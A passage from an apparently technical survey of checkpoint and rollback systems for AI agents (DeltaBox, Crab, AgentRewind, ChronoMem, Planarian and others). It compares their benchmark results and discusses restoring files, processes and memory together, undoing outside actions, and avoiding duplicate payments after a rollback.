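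None of the five restores outside services. Cline's choice of three restore options is convenient, but two of them restore only part of the state, as in the first two rows of the lid example. Even within what it covers, Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can save a checkpoint every few turns. If a test run crashes, a retry resumes from the last checkpoint. This suits tests in isolated environments, where few effects reach anyone outside the test.

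According to Wu and colleagues, an attempt to restore an agent faithfully can fail in five ways. The checkpoint may omit part of the agent's state, or combine parts from different moments. The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. The model may decide differently the second time, or the agent may have caused an outside effect that nobody recorded. They tested the five systems on 347 recorded tasks each and found that such failures were common, though the typical kind depended on the recovery boundary.

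In one of their examples, an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the record, the malicious code returns and the project still has a valid pass.

### Restoring files and processes together

A running program holds some of its files' contents in working memory. If a price list is rolled back to Monday's version but the program that loaded it on Tuesday keeps running, the agent may still quote Tuesday's prices. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores files and working memory together, fast enough for an agent to do it after almost every action.

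Very little changes between two steps of an agent's work. In the coding tasks they measured, an average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files' total size. DeltaBox therefore saves only changes:

1. It waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next response.
2. It freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top, so that later changes can't alter the saved ones.
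3. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares memory with the original until one of them changes something.
4. It writes a second copy of the process to storage, in case it later has to discard the duplicate.

To roll back, the system switches to the saved layers and starts a new process from the duplicate. The process gets no commands until the matching files are in place. Dong and colleagues compared the times on coding tasks in which an agent tries many branches of a solution and often backtracks.

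| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms, or 9.3 ms from storage |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copying files and repeating every earlier action | – | 14.2 s |

Managing state took 39% to 51% of total time with the alternatives and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. But without limits, its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can discard duplicates or skip checkpoints after actions that only read files. It covers only the project's files and the agent's processes, and does not undo changes made on outside services.

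In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) reduce checkpointing overhead differently, by identifying which steps need a checkpoint. Their software monitors each turn's effects on the operating system, and more than 75% of turns changed nothing needed for recovery. On command-line and code-repair tasks, restoring only the conversation led to a correct recovery 8% of the time, compared with 100% for Crab. Crab cut checkpoint data by up to 87%, and runs took at most 1.9% longer than fault-free runs.

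The 8% is a useful warning about products that save only messages. A restored conversation may describe files and programs that no longer exist.

### Returning to an earlier point with notes

DeltaBox and Crab can restore an earlier state but don't specify when an agent should do so. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to go back. The system saves a pair $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$ before each call to the model, where $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ is the agent's working directory. An agent that gets stuck can view a list of earlier points, pick one and write a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds all the notes so far to the restored context.

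The notes are included so that the agent knows it is not starting fresh. Without a record of its failed attempt, it would probably make the same choice again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered checklist. After each submission, the agent learned only the first item it had failed. A run failed after five consecutive submissions failed on the same item.

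| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Keep going, with a second model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

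One task shows the advantage of an intermediate checkpoint. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It chose a wrong setting, which made the cataloguing program overwrite the six files. An agent that kept going couldn't recreate them exactly. One that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, with the repairs intact and a note about the setting, and finished the task.

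The researchers also ran versions with one component missing, all with GPT-5.4.

| What returns to the checkpoint | Notes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Context and files | Yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Context and files | No | 51.2% |
| Nothing: the agent keeps going | None | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding. The agent then worked from a description of files that its abandoned attempt had changed. With the last row as the baseline, the interaction between restoring the context and restoring the files is $87.8 - 65.9 - 43.9 + 62.2 = 40.2$ points. This figure is approximate, because agents in the last row also had no notes and no option to rewind, but it is large enough to suggest that most of the benefit comes from restoring the two together.

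The tasks favour rewinding to some extent, since many include operations that ordinary tools can't undo and the agent learns from the checker when it has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or tokens in the main tests, so the results don't show which strategy is best when either is limited.

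### Rolling back a whole memory store

AgentRewind works within one task, while *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies rollback to memory that persists between sessions. It saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write, with a short description of what changed. A user can return to an earlier version by asking in ordinary language, for example "go back to before I mentioned the move to Lyon".

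To find the version, ChronoMem searches the descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by meaning. It scores each version $v$ from its rank in the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(v) = \frac{1}{k_0 + \mathrm{rank}_{\text{keyword}}(v)} + \frac{1}{k_0 + \mathrm{rank}_{\text{meaning}}(v)}$$

The constant $k_0$ is commonly 60. With that value, a version ranked first in one list and third in the other scores about 0.032, while one ranked first and fiftieth scores about 0.025. A separate model then reorders the best candidates.

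In the test, the agent read a complete conversation, was asked to go back to an earlier point, and then had to answer questions as if the later part had never happened. On long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, ChronoMem picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time, and the right version was among its top five 38.9% of the time. On MemoryAgentBench, it picked the right version 33.4% of the time according to the paper's table, or 39.4% according to its text.

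ChronoMem still improved answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 36.1 on LoCoMo, compared with 28.9 for ordinary retrieval from the unrestored memory. The score was 2.3 when the model was told to ignore everything after a certain point and nothing was restored.

ChronoMem restores versions exactly, so the main risk is choosing the wrong one. That mistake is serious because ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback. An operator would do better to look up the version and restore it by number, which the system also allows.

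Restoring the right version also removes anything valid that was added after the error. If the customer reported a broken doorbell after the mistaken address entered the memory, returning to the earlier snapshot would delete that report too, whereas deletion by provenance would keep it. ChronoMem also updates any separate search index only after it has restored the memory, and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds, so a search could still return withdrawn records.

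### Undoing changes on someone else's system

All these systems leave the courier's booking in place. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends recovery to outside services with compensating actions. Its unit of recovery is the statepoint, which combines a snapshot of the agent's files and processes with the agent's current position in a log of outside calls.

To create one, Planarian lets running tool calls finish, blocks new ones and freezes the agent's isolated machine while it saves everything. This pause replaces Chandy and Lamport's markers, since no call can be halfway through. To roll back, Planarian proceeds as follows:

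1. It stops the machine.
2. It works through the outside calls made since the statepoint, from last to first, and applies the compensating action for each.
3. It restores the files, and then the processes.

The sequence in step 2 matters when one change depends on another. If the agent added a Lyon address to a database and then an order that refers to it, the rollback has to delete the order before the address.

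Planarian has to prepare to reverse each change before it happens. When the agent changes a database, Planarian saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in a single transaction that either succeeds completely or has no effect. Planarian can later write back the old values and delete any rows the agent added.

Planarian rejects any request it can't make reversible, which is safe but restrictive. The prototype handles only SQL databases, so someone would have to write a rule for cancelling courier bookings. A message to a customer can't be unsent. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent works on. If someone else had corrected the same customer's row in the meantime, restoring the old values would erase the correction.

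Planarian keeps the agent's full context after a rollback and appends a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. AgentRewind cuts the context back and adds notes. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, leaving the old context in place lowered performance by 22 points, but Guo and colleagues didn't test Planarian with a shortened context, so it is unknown which approach works better for Planarian.

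In tests on three video games, Planarian let the model return to a saved state after losing. Within 100 steps, the model scored 15 times as high in Mario as it did without Planarian, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Rollback explains only part of the gain, because a version that took snapshots but never rolled back also beat the ordinary agent, perhaps because the pauses changed the games' timing.

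The timing tests used recorded tool calls so that every system did identical work. Planarian added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and under 3% for 16 software-building tasks, while full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 tasks that also changed an outside database, Planarian added 3%. Planarian does most of its saving while the agent waits for the model, so a faster model would leave less time to save state without delaying the agent.

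### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose an agent pays a courier and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent sees the delivery as unpaid and pays again. An ordinary program would send an identical request, which the payment service might recognise as a repeat. A language model may phrase the request differently or attach a new reference number, in which case the service treats it as a second payment.

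A harness can replay an earlier step, returning its recorded result without performing it, or re-execute it, letting the agent decide and act again. AgentRewind replays everything before the chosen checkpoint from its log, and *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab as returning stored responses for the same purpose. LangGraph re-executes everything after the checkpoint, so any payment made there can happen again.

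Replaying only the steps before a checkpoint would miss the payment in this example, because it belongs to the abandoned attempt, which the restored context no longer contains. The log of external actions therefore has to stay outside the recovery boundary, so that a rollback doesn't erase it.

One remedy is to use operation identifiers. The harness gives the payment for this delivery a fixed identifier and sends it with every attempt, and the service carries out only the first attempt. The harness has to create the identifier because a model might generate a new one after each restoration. The service also has to support these identifiers, and Mraz and colleagues note that retrying an outside action is safe only if repeating it has no further effect.

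*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a remedy for services that don't recognise repeated requests. The system logs every irreversible call. After a restoration, a language model compares each new call with the log, checking the amount and recipient but ignoring details such as timestamps. If the purpose is the same, the system returns the recorded response instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The comparison is the weak point, because the model has to distinguish a repeated payment from a genuine second one for the same amount.

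A crash in the middle of a call is harder. What the harness can safely do depends on the last thing it recorded:

- If it never sent the request, it can send it now.
- If it recorded the courier's confirmation, it can return that confirmation to the agent.
- If it sent the request but recorded no answer, it can't tell whether the booking exists.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) handles the third case by recording each intended action before sending it. If no answer arrived before the crash, the action keeps the status "unknown". The system may request a receipt if the service offers one, but it never simply repeats the call.

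### A consistent checkpoint can contain a bad plan

All the stores in a checkpoint can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Suppose that on Monday the customer confirmed her address in Lyon and the harness saved checkpoint A. On Tuesday the agent misread an old invoice, planned a delivery to Leeds and printed a label, and the harness saved checkpoint B. The memory, context and files in B all have Leeds as the delivery address. If the agent crashes on Wednesday and the harness restores the newest checkpoint, it will bring back the mistake.

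Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, therefore separate the newest checkpoint from the newest one that is fit for use. If $B_t$ is the set of checkpoints available at time $t$, the harness should look for

$$\ell_t = \max\{\,b \in B_t : b \text{ has the support of current evidence and rules}\,\}$$

where the maximum means the most recent. In the example, $\ell_t$ is A. The answer can change without any change to the checkpoint, because an approval may expire or the customer may move again.

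The harness must also decide what the agent may do after it is restored to a checkpoint. The checkpoint may be sound, but if the agent has since attempted a payment and the result is unknown, the harness must not retry the payment automatically. If no combination of checkpoint and action is permitted, the harness should stop and ask a person.

Zhang and Liu's tests, which included 20 paired tasks on files, showed that an agent can choose a bad checkpoint and still finish with a good result. If the agent restores a rejected version exactly and then repairs it, neither the accuracy of the restoration nor the correct final document reveals the error. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for which versions were acceptable. In the delivery example, the harness would need such a rule to reject checkpoint B, such as one that checks every planned address against the customer's last confirmation.
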